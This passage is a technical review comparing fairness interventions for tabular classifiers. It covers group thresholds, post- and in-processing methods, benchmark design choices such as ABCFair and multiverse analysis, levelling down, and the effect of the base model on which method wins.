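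### When thresholds fail

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases in which adjusting a trained model gives very poor results. Suppose half of all applicants would repay a loan, and the lender knows only each applicant's group and whether they have a good credit history. Group membership matches the true outcome 90% of the time, and credit history 80% of the time. Among people with the same outcome, group membership and credit history are unrelated.

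The most accurate yes/no classifier accepts everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 0, which is right 90% of the time. Any adjustment based on these decisions must treat everyone in a group alike, so it can equalise error rates only by accepting both groups at the same rate. Accuracy then falls to 50%, no better than guessing. A classifier that used only credit history would satisfy equalized odds and be right 80% of the time.

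This does not contradict the theorem, because the adjustment started from yes/no decisions. The perfect scores look like this:

| | Good credit history | Poor credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Group 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0, the lender accepts exactly the people with a good history, and so reproduces the 80% classifier using only the scores.

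Woodworth and colleagues' other example is more troubling because it affects scores too. Suppose the lender can use only a simple model, such as one with a single column. The group column gives the most accurate model, which ignores credit history and gives everyone in a group the same score. Adjusting the thresholds again reduces it to guessing, whereas a model trained with the fairness requirement would use credit history. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training has to take fairness into account, although their own procedure also corrects the model afterwards.

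Cruz and Hardt reply that no such case appeared among their 11,000 models. They think boosted trees probably come close to perfect scores on tabular data, but accept that this may be less true of smaller datasets such as MEPS. Their main result is therefore less reassuring for a lender that has to use a short scorecard, a situation closer to Woodworth and colleagues' second example.

*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) proves that thresholds work on imperfect scores if the scores are multicalibrated. A multicalibrated score is right on average in many overlapping subsets of people, including subsets defined by the predictions of other models. If a score is multicalibrated for a given class of models, thresholds on it are as accurate as the best fair model in that class.

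The one-column model fails this test. It gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.9, which is right on average, but the true figure is 0.97 for people with a good credit history and 0.69 for the rest. In practice, multicalibration is more useful than the original theorem because a researcher can check a score for errors in particular subsets without knowing anyone's true probability.

### When the decision-maker cannot use group membership

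A lender can apply a separate threshold to each group only if it knows each applicant's group, and using that information may be unlawful. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, give the example of the US Supreme Court's ban on using race in college admissions. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, note that needing sensitive information for every prediction also raises privacy concerns.

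The thresholds in Cruz and Hardt's study use each person's race at decision time, while the reductions method can work without it. Some of the competing methods may have performed worse partly because they were solving a harder problem.

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) gives a version of threshold adjustment for when a person's group is unknown. It trains a second model to predict the probability of each group from the other columns, then averages the group thresholds, weighted by those probabilities. If the thresholds are 0.5 for group A and 0.4 for group B, an applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to group B gets a threshold of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.43. This rule is for demographic parity, while equalized odds needs a model that predicts group and outcome together. The training data still has to record people's groups,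 and a court might object to predicted race as well as recorded race.

Xian and Zhao compared this method with others that don't need the group, on Adult, COMPAS, the folktables income task and a set of online biographies. In-processing methods sometimes reached higher accuracy, as Woodworth and colleagues' argument suggests, but in most cases they could not make the gap as small as post-processing could. Xian and Zhao think this is because in-processing methods are hard to optimise. The reductions method has to train many models to converge, and adversarial training is unstable.

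The accuracy advantage of in-processing may be partly due to the test design. On Adult and COMPAS, the post-processing methods trained their models on 35% of the data and used another 35% to fit the adjustment, whereas the in-processing methods trained on the full 70%. Even so, these results support threshold adjustment less strongly than Cruz and Hardt's, since neither approach did better at every level of fairness.

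Hou and Zhang also prove that when the group is unknown, even the best possible method loses accuracy because it misidentifies some people's groups, and a very strict fairness limit can leave a classifier with almost no predictive value. Xian and Zhao's analysis similarly shows that errors in predicting the group reduce accuracy more as the allowed gap shrinks. In their experiments, models with access to the group were generally more accurate, and adjusting them usually produced smaller gaps.

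*CAFP* (2026) proposes a simpler method that avoids predicting the group. It runs the trained model twice for each person, once with each value of the sensitive attribute, and averages the two predictions. This removes the model's direct use of the attribute but not its use of other columns that carry the same information. In Kamiran and Calders' test, deleting the sex column from census data barely changed the gap, so averaging over it may not do much either.

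### Random decisions

Exact equalized odds may require deciding some cases by lottery, so two people with identical records can receive different decisions. Many applicants would consider that unfair, and an official might find it hard to defend.

Relaxing the fairness constraint slightly often removes the need for random decisions. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, exact parity required random decisions, but allowing a gap of 0.05 let each group use a fixed threshold. Xian and Zhao also suggest accepting approximate fairness to avoid randomness. Hardt and colleagues showed that a lender who only wants equal true positive rates never needs random decisions if the ROC curves are continuous, because it can always find one threshold per group that works.

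The objection also applies to some of the alternatives. Exponentiated gradient, one of the two strongest competitors in Cruz and Hardt's study, picks at random among its trained models for each decision.

### Thresholds in practice

Cruz and Hardt fitted their thresholds on validation data from very large samples. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested a more typical use, applying Fairlearn's threshold tool to eight tasks with thresholds fitted on the training data. The tool reduced the demographic parity difference in 9 of the 14 cases where the difference started above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 0.05.

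A careful user could avoid most of the failures. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and these tiny groups determined the size of the reported gap. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records raised the number of successes from 9 to 13 out of 14 cases.

The last failure came from a random forest that predicted Portuguese pupils' maths results. A random forest fits its training data almost perfectly, so its scores there are misleadingly good, and thresholds based on them work badly on new people. Thresholds fitted on the training data increased the gap from 0.235 to 0.363, while thresholds fitted on separate data reduced it to 0.007. However, logistic regression and boosted trees improved less with separate data than with the training data.

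Small initial gaps pose a different problem, because the tool can widen them. On a set of farm loans, it increased the gap between types of business from 0.009 to 0.031. Cruz and Hardt's relaxed version should be less likely to do this, because a model whose gap is already within the limit needs no adjustment.

The tool can also close a gap in an undesirable way. With boosted trees on consumer loans, it made the disparate impact ratio almost perfect, but the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group. Only 20% actually defaulted. The predictions rose partly because the tool was set to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters as a group the same weight as the more numerous non-defaulters.

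### Other fairness criteria, data and outputs

Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds and only tabular data. They take no position on whether error rates should be equal.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites proofs that group-specific thresholds are also the best possible rule for demographic parity, for equal true positive rates alone, and for equal false positive rates alone. For equal positive predictive value, the best rule still uses a threshold for each group, but that threshold may be an upper limit. A lender would then accept the people who score below it, which few lenders would want to do.

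Experiments on other criteria mostly support post-processing, though they are less decisive than the census study. Xian and Zhao found similar results for demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equalized odds. On a text dataset of 393,423 biographies, with 28 occupations to predict, post-processing reached smaller gaps between groups than adversarial training did. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) extends post-processing to several criteria at once, including predictive value, and tests it on COMPAS and the folktables income task. It compares the new method only with other post-processing methods, so it doesn't show whether in-processing could do better.

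Defrance, Buyl and De Bie tested the error-parity package against nine pre-processing and in-processing methods, all on neural networks. On the folktables health insurance task, they set a strict limit on how far any group's selection rate could differ from the average, with groups defined separately by sex, age and race. The unconstrained network was 78.8% accurate. Error-parity met the limit and was 77.5% accurate. The only other method to meet it, exponentiated gradient, was 49.6% accurate.

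The result reversed when they judged the methods on risk scores instead of yes/no decisions. They measured how often a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person with a negative one. The unconstrained network reached 81.2%. Error-parity reached only about 68% to 70%, because the package is designed to produce decisions and loses much of the information in the scores. One in-processing method designed for scores stayed at 81.2% at every fairness limit they tried. Thresholds would work well for a bank that automatically accepts or rejects applicants, but a court that gives judges a risk score would need a different method.

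## The view that the best method depends on the requirements of the task

With the same data and the same kind of network, group thresholds gave the best results for yes/no decisions but poor results for risk scores. Some researchers conclude from results like this that nobody can identify the best method without first specifying the task. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie make the fullest case for this view in ABCFair. They object that earlier benchmarks looked for the best method on each dataset, although two organisations with similar data may need different things from a method.

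### Four requirements that change the comparison

The stage at which a method intervenes determines who can use it. Pre-processing needs the training data, so a hospital that buys a finished risk model from a vendor cannot use it. A body that publishes a dataset can repair the data but can't guarantee that the classifiers others train on it will be fair. The stage also determines whether a method needs each person's group at decision time, as group thresholds do and reweighing does not. A benchmark that ranks these two methods only by accuracy and fairness gap does not measure this difference.

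Methods also differ in how they represent sensitive attributes. The simplest format has two groups, such as men and women. A categorical format allows any number of groups, including intersections such as black women. A parallel format checks several attributes one at a time, so it looks for a gap by race and then for a gap by sex. Suppose a lender accepts these numbers of applicants:

| | Women | Men |
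|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The lender accepts 20% of women and 20% of men, and 20% of black applicants and 20% of white applicants, so the parallel format shows no gap. The intersecting format shows that the lender accepts black women and white men a third as often as black men and white women. However, the intersecting format has smaller groups, which makes its measurements noisier.

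The third requirement is the fairness notion. Learned Fair Representations and Prejudice Remover aim only at equal selection rates, so a benchmark that scores them on true positive rates tests them on something they were not designed for. Terminology is also inconsistent. Some authors use "demographic parity" as a synonym for group fairness, while others treat it as one type of group fairness. The formula for "equalized odds difference" in Simson, Fabris and Kern's study of Bank Marketing includes only the gap in true positive rates.

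Finally, a benchmark can measure fairness on yes/no decisions ("hard" outputs) or on risk scores ("soft" outputs). Suppose four people in group A have scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and four in group B have 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.35. The average score is 0.5 in both groups, so the scores satisfy demographic parity. But a threshold of 0.5 accepts two people from group A and three from group B. A judge who reads the scores and a bank that applies the threshold would disagree about whether the model treats the groups equally.

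### What ABCFair found

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie built a test bed in which a researcher can set each of these requirements. They ran ten methods (four pre-processing, five in-processing and one post-processing, the error-parity package) on the five folktables census tasks and a small school dataset. Their seven fairness notions compare groups on selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate, positive predictive value, false omission rate (the share of rejected people who are truly positive), accuracy and F1 score. Every method used a neural network tuned for accuracy alone, and they averaged the results over five random seeds.

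They measure a violation by comparing each group with the whole population:

violation = the largest value, over all groups, of |group's rate ÷ overall rate − 1|

In the lender example from the first section, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.18 and the overall rate is 0.24, so the violation is 0.25. They then set a limit on the violation and look for the method that performs best within it, because they expect an organisation to have such a limit in mind.

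Changing only the format of the sensitive attributes changed the size of the fairness violation. On the census task of predicting public health insurance, the risk scores of one unconstrained network had a demographic parity violation of 0.046 with two groups, 0.17 with attributes in parallel and 0.48 with intersecting groups.

The next table shows three of the ten methods on this task. The first three columns give the accuracy of yes/no decisions within a limit on the demographic parity violation. The last column shows how well the risk scores rank people across the formats and limits tested, using the measure described in the previous section. The unconstrained network scored 78.8% on accuracy and 81.2% on ranking.

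| Method | Two groups, limit 0.10 | Intersecting groups, limit 0.50 | Parallel attributes, limit 0.10 | Ranking by risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-parity (group thresholds) | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.5% | about 68–70% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 72.3% | 72.3% | 49.6% | about 65–71% |
| Fairret, KL version (a penalty during training) | 78.8% | limit not met | limit not met | 81.2% |

With two groups, seven of the ten methods were within 0.1 points of each other. The limit was easy to meet, since the unconstrained network's violation was only 0.11. With intersecting groups or parallel attributes, only error-parity and exponentiated gradient met the strictest limits. On the same task, a researcher could therefore report a tie, a clear win for thresholds or, on risk scores, a clear win for fairret.

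LAFTR and Prejudice Remover also did well on equal true positive rates, which neither method targets directly. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie suggest that in-processing methods may remove bias at a deeper level, whereas pre-processing methods improve one fairness notion efficiently but struggle to get violations very low.

The evidence is limited because the paper gives detailed results for only one of the five census tasks and tests only one post-processing method. It also uses neural networks, so it is unclear whether the same pattern would hold for boosted trees, which were the most accurate models in Cruz and Hardt's study.

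### Which labels count as correct

The best method also depends on whether accuracy should be measured against the recorded outcomes or against unbiased ones. This requirement is easy to miss because most datasets contain only the recorded outcomes. If those are biased, a fairer classifier will look less accurate even when its decisions are better.

Suppose 60 of 100 boys and 60 of 100 girls would pass an exam, and the teachers' only mistake is to predict that 20 of those 60 boys will fail. A classifier that copies the teachers selects girls at a rate 20 points higher than boys. It is 100% accurate on the teachers' predictions and 90% accurate on the real results. A classifier that identifies exactly the pupils who would pass selects boys and girls at the same rate, and is 90% accurate on the teachers' predictions and 100% accurate on the real results. A benchmark that uses the teachers'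 predictions as labels therefore shows a trade-off between fairness and accuracy that is absent when the real results are used.

In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, Lenders and Calders (2022) presented data that make this comparison possible. They used school records that include pupils' actual results, and asked people to predict from the other columns who would pass. The predictions were biased against boys. Researchers had run such tests on simulated data before, but *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, the fuller account of the dataset, argues that simulations are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions.

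Defrance, Buyl and De Bie trained their methods on human predictions for 856 pupils. When they also tested on those predictions, they saw the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness. When they tested on the pupils' actual results, which were less biased, accuracy rose as the gap between groups shrank. The methods with the best trade-offs on the human predictions did worse on the actual results, so the choice of test labels reversed the ranking.

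Two later papers support this finding on the same data. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets researchers write their assumptions about how the labels became biased as a logic program. This method had a higher F1 score than competing interventions on the real results, although those interventions appeared better on the biased labels. *Talking Trees* (2025) used the ABCFair protocol to test decision trees that a language model builds. Asking the model to protect gender improved accuracy and reduced five of seven fairness violations, but the benefit did not automatically extend to parents' education, the other sensitive attribute.

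All three results come from one small dataset, and the researchers created the annotators' bias by priming them to expect less of boys. Real results may also reflect unequal schooling. Still, the finding matters for COMPAS, where nobody can check whether a method that looks inaccurate is correcting for biased arrests.

### The researcher's own choices

Even a fully specified task leaves many small decisions to the researcher. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured the effect of these decisions with a multiverse analysis, in which a researcher runs every combination of reasonable choices and reports all the results instead of picking one analysis. Psychologists developed the technique after many of their published findings failed to replicate.

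They predicted public health insurance from the folktables data, with race as the sensitive attribute, and varied nine decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Columns to leave out | None, race, sex, or both |
| Racial groups to drop from training | None, the smallest, the two smallest, all but the two largest, or "some other race" |
| Rescale numeric columns | Yes or no |
| Age | As recorded, in ten-year bands, or in three or four equal-sized groups |
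| Income | As recorded, in $10,000 bands, or in three or four equal-sized groups |
| Ordered categories | Yes/no columns or a single number |
| Model | Logistic regression, elastic net (a variant of it), random forest or boosted trees |
| Stratify the split | No, by outcome, by race, or by both |
| Cut-off for decisions | A score of 0.5, or a cut-off that marks off 10% or 25% of people |

The options combine into 61,440 pipelines. The equalized odds difference ranged from 0 to 1, the widest range possible, and was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19). Many pipelines with similar F1 scores had very different equalized odds differences, so a developer could often have found a fairer model without losing performance.

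Most of the variance in the fairness metric came from two decisions, how to stratify the split between training and test data and which cut-off to use. Stratifying a split means keeping the share of each outcome or group the same in both sets. Stratification accounted for 37.5% of the variance, the cut-off for 8.1%, and their interaction for 31.3%. No other decision or combination reached 1%. When the split was stratified by outcome, the 10% cut-off gave the least fair models, but with every other kind of split it gave the fairest models on average. Studying either decision alone would not have revealed this interaction. Papers often mention such details briefly or not at all.

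Simson, Pfisterer and Kern then kept each model the same and changed only how they evaluated it. They compared either all racial groups separately or the largest group with everyone else, and they either kept or removed certain groups from the test data. They also tested on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as the residents of Los Angeles. This gave 28 scores for each model and 1,720,320 in total. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One typical model scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

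A developer could exploit this by choosing the evaluation that makes a discriminatory model look fair, which Simson, Pfisterer and Kern call "fairness hacking". Other researchers had used the term for switching to a more flattering metric, but here the metric stays the same. Publishing all 28 scores would make the practice much harder, and it takes little computation because the model needs no retraining. Studying the design decisions also takes little computation, since a random 1% of the pipelines gave almost the same estimates of which decisions mattered most as the full set.

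The size of the spread probably reflects tiny groups as much as evaluation in general. The smallest racial group was 0.01% of the data, and the metric takes the largest gap between any two groups, so a handful of people can push the score close to 1. The study also covers only one prediction task and includes no fairness interventions, so it shows that scores change but not that the ranking of interventions changes. Some choices matter much less. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, changed only the numerical precision of a fixed model's arithmetic and found no change in any pass or fail verdict in their main tests.

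Simson, Fabris and Kern provide evidence about rankings in *Lazy Data Practices*, which examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 papers. The choices they tested all came from published work, unlike the options in the multiverse analysis. Of the 59 papers that described how they handled race in COMPAS, 53 reduced it to two groups. Ten of the 22 papers on German Credit used a sex column that the data cannot support.

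The stability of a ranking also depends on the metric. In their test on seven published versions of Bank Marketing, fairness rankings on one version hardly predicted those on another, but rankings by demographic parity agreed better across versions than rankings by true positive rates. They think this is because a selection rate uses everyone in the test set, while a true positive rate uses only the people with a positive outcome. Between two of the versions, the second-best model by true positive rates became the second-worst.

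### Gaps that close because one group does worse

A parity metric measures the gap between two groups but does not show which group's rate changed. In the lender example, the demographic parity difference falls to zero whether the lender raises group B's selection rate from 0.18 to 0.30 or cuts group A's from 0.30 to 0.18, although applicants would see these as different results.

Studies of image and language models found that interventions often "level down", making results worse for every group. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested whether this also happens on tabular data. They applied eight interventions to Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and MEPS with four base models, for 32 tasks with one sensitive attribute and 12 with two. They ran each combination 20 times.

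The interventions produced a zero-sum pattern. Across the 256 pairings of a method with a single-attribute task, the privileged group's selection rate fell significantly in 52% and rose in 7%. The unprivileged group's rate rose in 64% and fell in 3%. True and false positive rates followed the same pattern. With two attributes, the most privileged of the four groups tended to lose and the least privileged to gain.

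The methods differ in how much of the change in selection rates comes from each group. The table shows average selection rates across the 32 tasks for three of the eight methods. The last column is the share of the reduction in the gap that came from lowering the privileged group's selection rate, calculated from the averages.

| Method | Privileged group | Unprivileged group | Gap | Share from privileged group's losses |
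|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.489 | 0.348 | 0.141 | |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.462 | 0.354 | 0.108 | about 80% |
| Reweighing | 0.446 | 0.385 | 0.061 | about 55% |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 0.465 | 0.392 | 0.073 | about 35% |

Reweighing leaves the smallest demographic parity difference, but equalized odds post-processing selects more people from both groups. An organisation that mainly wants to help the unprivileged group might reasonably prefer post-processing.

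Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that the pattern differs from that in image models because image models fit their training data almost perfectly under a fairness constraint and then do badly on new cases. In their own tests, the average training error was 9%, and the interventions had the same effects on the groups in the training data as in the test data.

They also tried to avoid the privileged group's losses by applying MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group and keeping the original predictions for everyone else. MirrorFair, a recent method, trains one model on the original data and another on a copy altered to represent counterfactual cases, then combines their predictions. Compared with applying MirrorFair to both groups, the privileged group's selection rate was higher in 19 of the 32 tasks, while the unprivileged group's was no different in 31. Accuracy was similar in 28. The demographic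 parity difference was significantly worse in 16 tasks and better in only one, even though the change left one group better off and the other no worse off.

This approach doesn't suit every task. It raised the overall selection rate by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.023 for ordinary MirrorFair, but a bank with a fixed number of loans can't select more people. It also requires knowing each person's group. Being selected is not always a benefit, since some of the extra loans would go to people who can't repay them.

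### The case for one ranking

People who want a single ranking can reply that this view leaves practitioners without usable guidance. ABCFair's settings produce 98 possible tables of results and 294 possible plots for only ten methods. Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that no method won everywhere, and they planned to build a tool that would choose a suitable intervention for each situation, which suggests that they also saw a need for guidance. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* likewise compares prompting methods with conventional ones because separate tests had left software engineers without clear advice.

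They can also argue that counting settings exaggerates the problem, because many fairness metrics are correlated. Friedler and colleagues found two clusters of metrics, and the three fairness metrics in Chen, Li and colleagues' study were positively correlated. *Fair Enough* (2021) grouped a larger set by their behaviour on seven datasets and proposed measuring one from each cluster. *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (2021) proposed a procedure for finding a small subset that represents the rest. *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (2020) introduced a new metric, Fair Efficiency, for comparing methods.

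Correlated metrics can still rank two methods differently. Chen, Li and colleagues compared MirrorFair with a simple threshold that gives the unprivileged group the same selection rate as the privileged group. The threshold did better on demographic parity in 19 of 32 tasks but worse on equal true positive rates in 21. *FairFLRep* (2025), on repairing neural networks, found that the disparate impact ratio and the demographic parity difference tend to improve together, but that optimising one metric for race sometimes made others worse. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports that metrics often led to conflicting conclusions about the same model and data, and that the conclusions also changed with the choice of threshold and the definition of groups. *Fair Enough* warns that choosing one metric is risky when metrics in the same cluster disagree.

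The demand for guidance is harder to dismiss, but meeting it doesn't require a single ranking. In ABCFair's results on health insurance, which method won depended mostly on whether the output was a decision or a score. An organisation that knows which output it needs, and whether it may use group membership at decision time, can rule out most of the candidate methods, although the evidence for this comes from one task and one kind of model.

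Defrance, Bied and colleagues write in their work on BiMi Sheets that "no general leaderboard can exist" for these interventions, because what counts as bias depends so much on the setting. They instead propose a standard information sheet for each method, which states the stage at which it intervenes, the compatible models and data, the group formats, the fairness notion and any guarantees. They have published 24 sheets in a searchable database, so practitioners can find methods that meet their requirements.

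Existing documentation makes it difficult to find a method that meets a task's requirements. Researchers checked the online documentation of 20 methods in five toolkits, and for 13 of them could not find a clear statement of whether the method handles more than two groups. For AI Fairness 360's version of reweighing, one of the most widely recommended interventions, they also could not find which fairness notion it is designed to achieve.

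## Whether the choice of base model changes which method wins

An organisation choosing among the interventions that fit its task may be using a different base model from the one in the benchmark. The base model can change the accuracy of every method, the size of the gap between groups before any intervention, and the ranking of the methods.

The choice of base model matters much more when it changes the ranking of methods than when it changes only their accuracy. If boosted trees make every method three points more accurate than logistic regression does, the best method is the same on both. But if the ranking changes, a researcher who tested only on logistic regression could recommend the wrong method to someone who uses boosted trees.

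### Accuracy

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* gives results for six models with no fairness intervention on the same 120 tasks. The tasks combine the five folktables prediction problems with three sensitive attributes (sex, race and age) and eight US states. Four are conventional models with default settings, including k-nearest neighbours, which predicts a person's outcome from the most similar people in the training data. The other two, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, are tabular foundation models. Developers train a foundation model once on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. Given the labelled and unlabelled rows of a new table, the model then predicts the missing outcomes without further training.

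| Base model, no intervention | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 77.1% | 0.120 | 0.140 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| Random forest | 74.5% | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 74.4% | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.107 | 0.134 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 0.106 | 0.139 |

The most accurate model is 5.5 points ahead of the least accurate and 2.7 points ahead of XGBoost. These gaps are large compared with those between interventions. In Defrance, Buyl and De Bie's test with two groups, seven of ten methods finished within 0.1 points of each other. Part of the lead over XGBoost may arise because XGBoost was run with its default settings, since tuning often improves boosted trees.

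In Cruz and Hardt's study, boosted trees were the most accurate models on all five census tasks. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) has since compared 23 models on 94 public biomedical datasets, tuning nearly all the models with up to 100 settings each. A foundation model was among the five best on 88 datasets, and a tree-based model was on 57. The foundation model TabICLv2 had the best average rank, 8.0 among 21 models, compared with 9.1 for CatBoost and 10.0 for LightGBM, both boosted-tree models. However, all three were among the ten models with the best average ranks, and no two of those ten differed significantly. The foundation models are also slow. TabICLv2 typically took 24 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, while CatBoost took 0.05.

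The lead seems clearer on very small tables. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which presents a new group of foundation models, includes the November 2026 leaderboard of TabBench-Bio, an independent benchmark that gives each model only 100 training rows. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which score models by which others they beat, and fixes a default random forest at 1,000. The top entry has 1,240, which on the usual Elo scale means it beats the forest in about 80% of comparisons. No default tree-based model is in the top ten. Medical tables differ from records of borrowers or defendants, but several fairness datasets are also small, so a benchmark with no base models newer than boosted trees may no longer include the most accurate model available.

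### The gap before any intervention

The six models in the 120-task comparison differ in accuracy but have nearly the same average fairness gaps. The demographic parity difference ranges from 0.106 to 0.121, and the equalized odds difference from 0.134 to 0.147. The two foundation models are the most accurate and have the largest demographic parity differences.

Even a perfect classifier would reproduce the gap between groups' positive rates in the recorded labels, which is 0.20 in Adult, so greater accuracy does not necessarily reduce the parity difference. As models become more accurate, their selection rates tend to approach the recorded rates.

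Averages over many tasks can hide larger effects on single datasets. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* tested six classifiers on five datasets, with 20 random splits each. The table gives the results before any intervention, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

| Base model | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity difference | Adult: true positive rate, women | Adult: gap in true positive rates | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: parity difference |
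|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Neural network | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The paper almost certainly swapped the XGBoost and LightGBM results for COMPAS with those for credit card defaults, and the table here puts them back. As printed, the two models are 81% to 82% accurate on COMPAS, where the other four reach 65% to 68%, but only 67% accurate on credit card defaults, where predicting no default for everyone is right 78% of the time. Trusting the printed results would lead a reader to conclude that boosted trees remove nearly all of the sex gap on COMPAS.

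Even after the correction, the size of the gap before any intervention depends on the base model. On COMPAS, the parity difference is 0.13 for the random forest and 0.23 for logistic regression. An intervention that halved the gap for logistic regression would bring it to about the level of the untreated forest, though the forest is three points less accurate.

On Adult, logistic regression identifies 18% of the women with high incomes, and XGBoost identifies 34%. But XGBoost also identifies more of the men, about 57% instead of 45%, so the gap in true positive rates only falls from 0.27 to 0.23. The optimised version of Correlation Tuning, the pre-processing method that the paper proposes, raises logistic regression's rate for women to 36%, almost the same as XGBoost's. It also cuts the gap to 0.02, though it lowers accuracy by one point. A researcher who looked only at women's results could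 mistake a better base model for a successful intervention.

### Evidence that the order stays the same

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, tested whether a post-processing method keeps its lead when the model underneath changes. Their method leaves a trained model alone and adds a correction to each person's score:

new score = original score + correction

A small model, often a linear one, calculates the correction from the person's record, and does not need to know the person's group at decision time. The training objective for this small model is

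distance between the new and original scores + η × gap

This objective closely resembles the penalty method of in-processing, with the distance in place of the prediction loss. Ţifrea and colleagues proved that for linear and logistic regression the two objectives have the same solution, whatever the penalty and its weight, because the distance equals the extra prediction loss.

Squared error is the simplest case. Suppose a model has to give the same score to two people whose outcomes are 0 and 1. The best score is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. If a fairness penalty pushes the score to 0.7, the average squared error rises to (0.49 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.29. The increase of 0.04 equals the squared distance between the two scores, 0.2 × 0.2. Minimising the squared distance plus the penalty after training is therefore the same as minimising the loss plus the penalty during training. If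 a benchmark finds a large difference between the two approaches for these simple models, it is probably measuring how well each one was optimised.

The proof does not cover random forests, boosted trees or neural networks, so Ţifrea and colleagues ran experiments, mainly comparing FRAPPÉ with FairProjection. FairProjection, which Alghamdi and colleagues published in 2022, adjusts a finished model's scores with a different formula for each group, and had done much better than earlier post-processing methods. The first comparison used random forests on Adult, COMPAS and two sets of school records, one from the United States and one from Brazil. FRAPPÉ reduced the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates by 53%, 37%, 32% and 50% compared with FairProjection, while increasing prediction error by no more than 2%. Ţifrea and colleagues found the same trends when they replaced the forests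 with boosted trees and logistic regression.

This is reasonable evidence that the ranking of post-processing methods does not depend much on the base model. However, a stable ranking is easiest to achieve with these methods, because they mostly work with finished scores and do not affect how the model learns. The results for the other base models are plots, without a count of how often two methods changed places. Ţifrea and colleagues also designed the winning method and took the results for competing methods from Alghamdi and colleagues' public code.

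The amount of data on group membership had a much larger effect in these tests. When every training row in Adult recorded the person's sex, the in-processing and post-processing versions of the same method did about equally well. When only 0.1% of rows did, the in-processing version quickly removed the gap for those few people while the gap in the test data grew. It did no better than a baseline that replaces randomly chosen model decisions with the favourable outcome, whereas the post-processing version kept its accuracy.

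*Where to Intervene?* compares all three types of intervention. It applies eight methods to XGBoost, logistic regression and random forests, on four datasets with 20 random seeds. The setting is unusual, because the models learn from artificial records that protect the privacy of the real people. A program measures patterns in the real training data, adds random noise, and generates new records with similar patterns. The noise guarantees differential privacy, which limits how much any one person can affect the result. For two datasets that differ in one person's record, the probability of any given output can differ by a factor of at most

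e^ε

A small ε means strong privacy. At ε = 0.05 the factor is about 1.05. The study used twelve values from 0.05 to 20.

To compare methods on accuracy and fairness together, the researchers calculated the distance from a perfect result:

score = √(0.5 × (1 − accuracy)² + 0.5 × gap²)

The lender's original classifier has an accuracy of 0.795 and a parity difference of 0.12, which gives a score of 0.168. Group thresholds that bring the difference to zero reduce accuracy to 0.785 but improve the score to 0.152 (lower is better). Across all the tests, the best post-processing method scored better than the best pre-processing method in 72.8% of comparisons and better than the best in-processing method in 79.2%.

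Post-processing did best with each of the three base models, and the three types of intervention occupied similar regions of the plots. Logistic regression was the most sensitive, especially on Adult and for metrics that depend on true positive rates, but the types ranked in the same order. The percentages pool the three models, so they don't show whether post-processing did best as often on logistic regression as on XGBoost. They also cover only gaps in selection rates and true positive rates. For the gap in accuracy between groups, adding an intervention helped in only 40% of cases.

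The post-processing methods had one advantage in the main test, because they could fit their adjustments to real records while the other methods had only artificial ones. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they repeated the test with private records for this step, and when they tuned the in-processing methods. The program used to generate the artificial data mattered more than the base model. With a second generator, the models were much less accurate than on real data, and no intervention recovered the loss.

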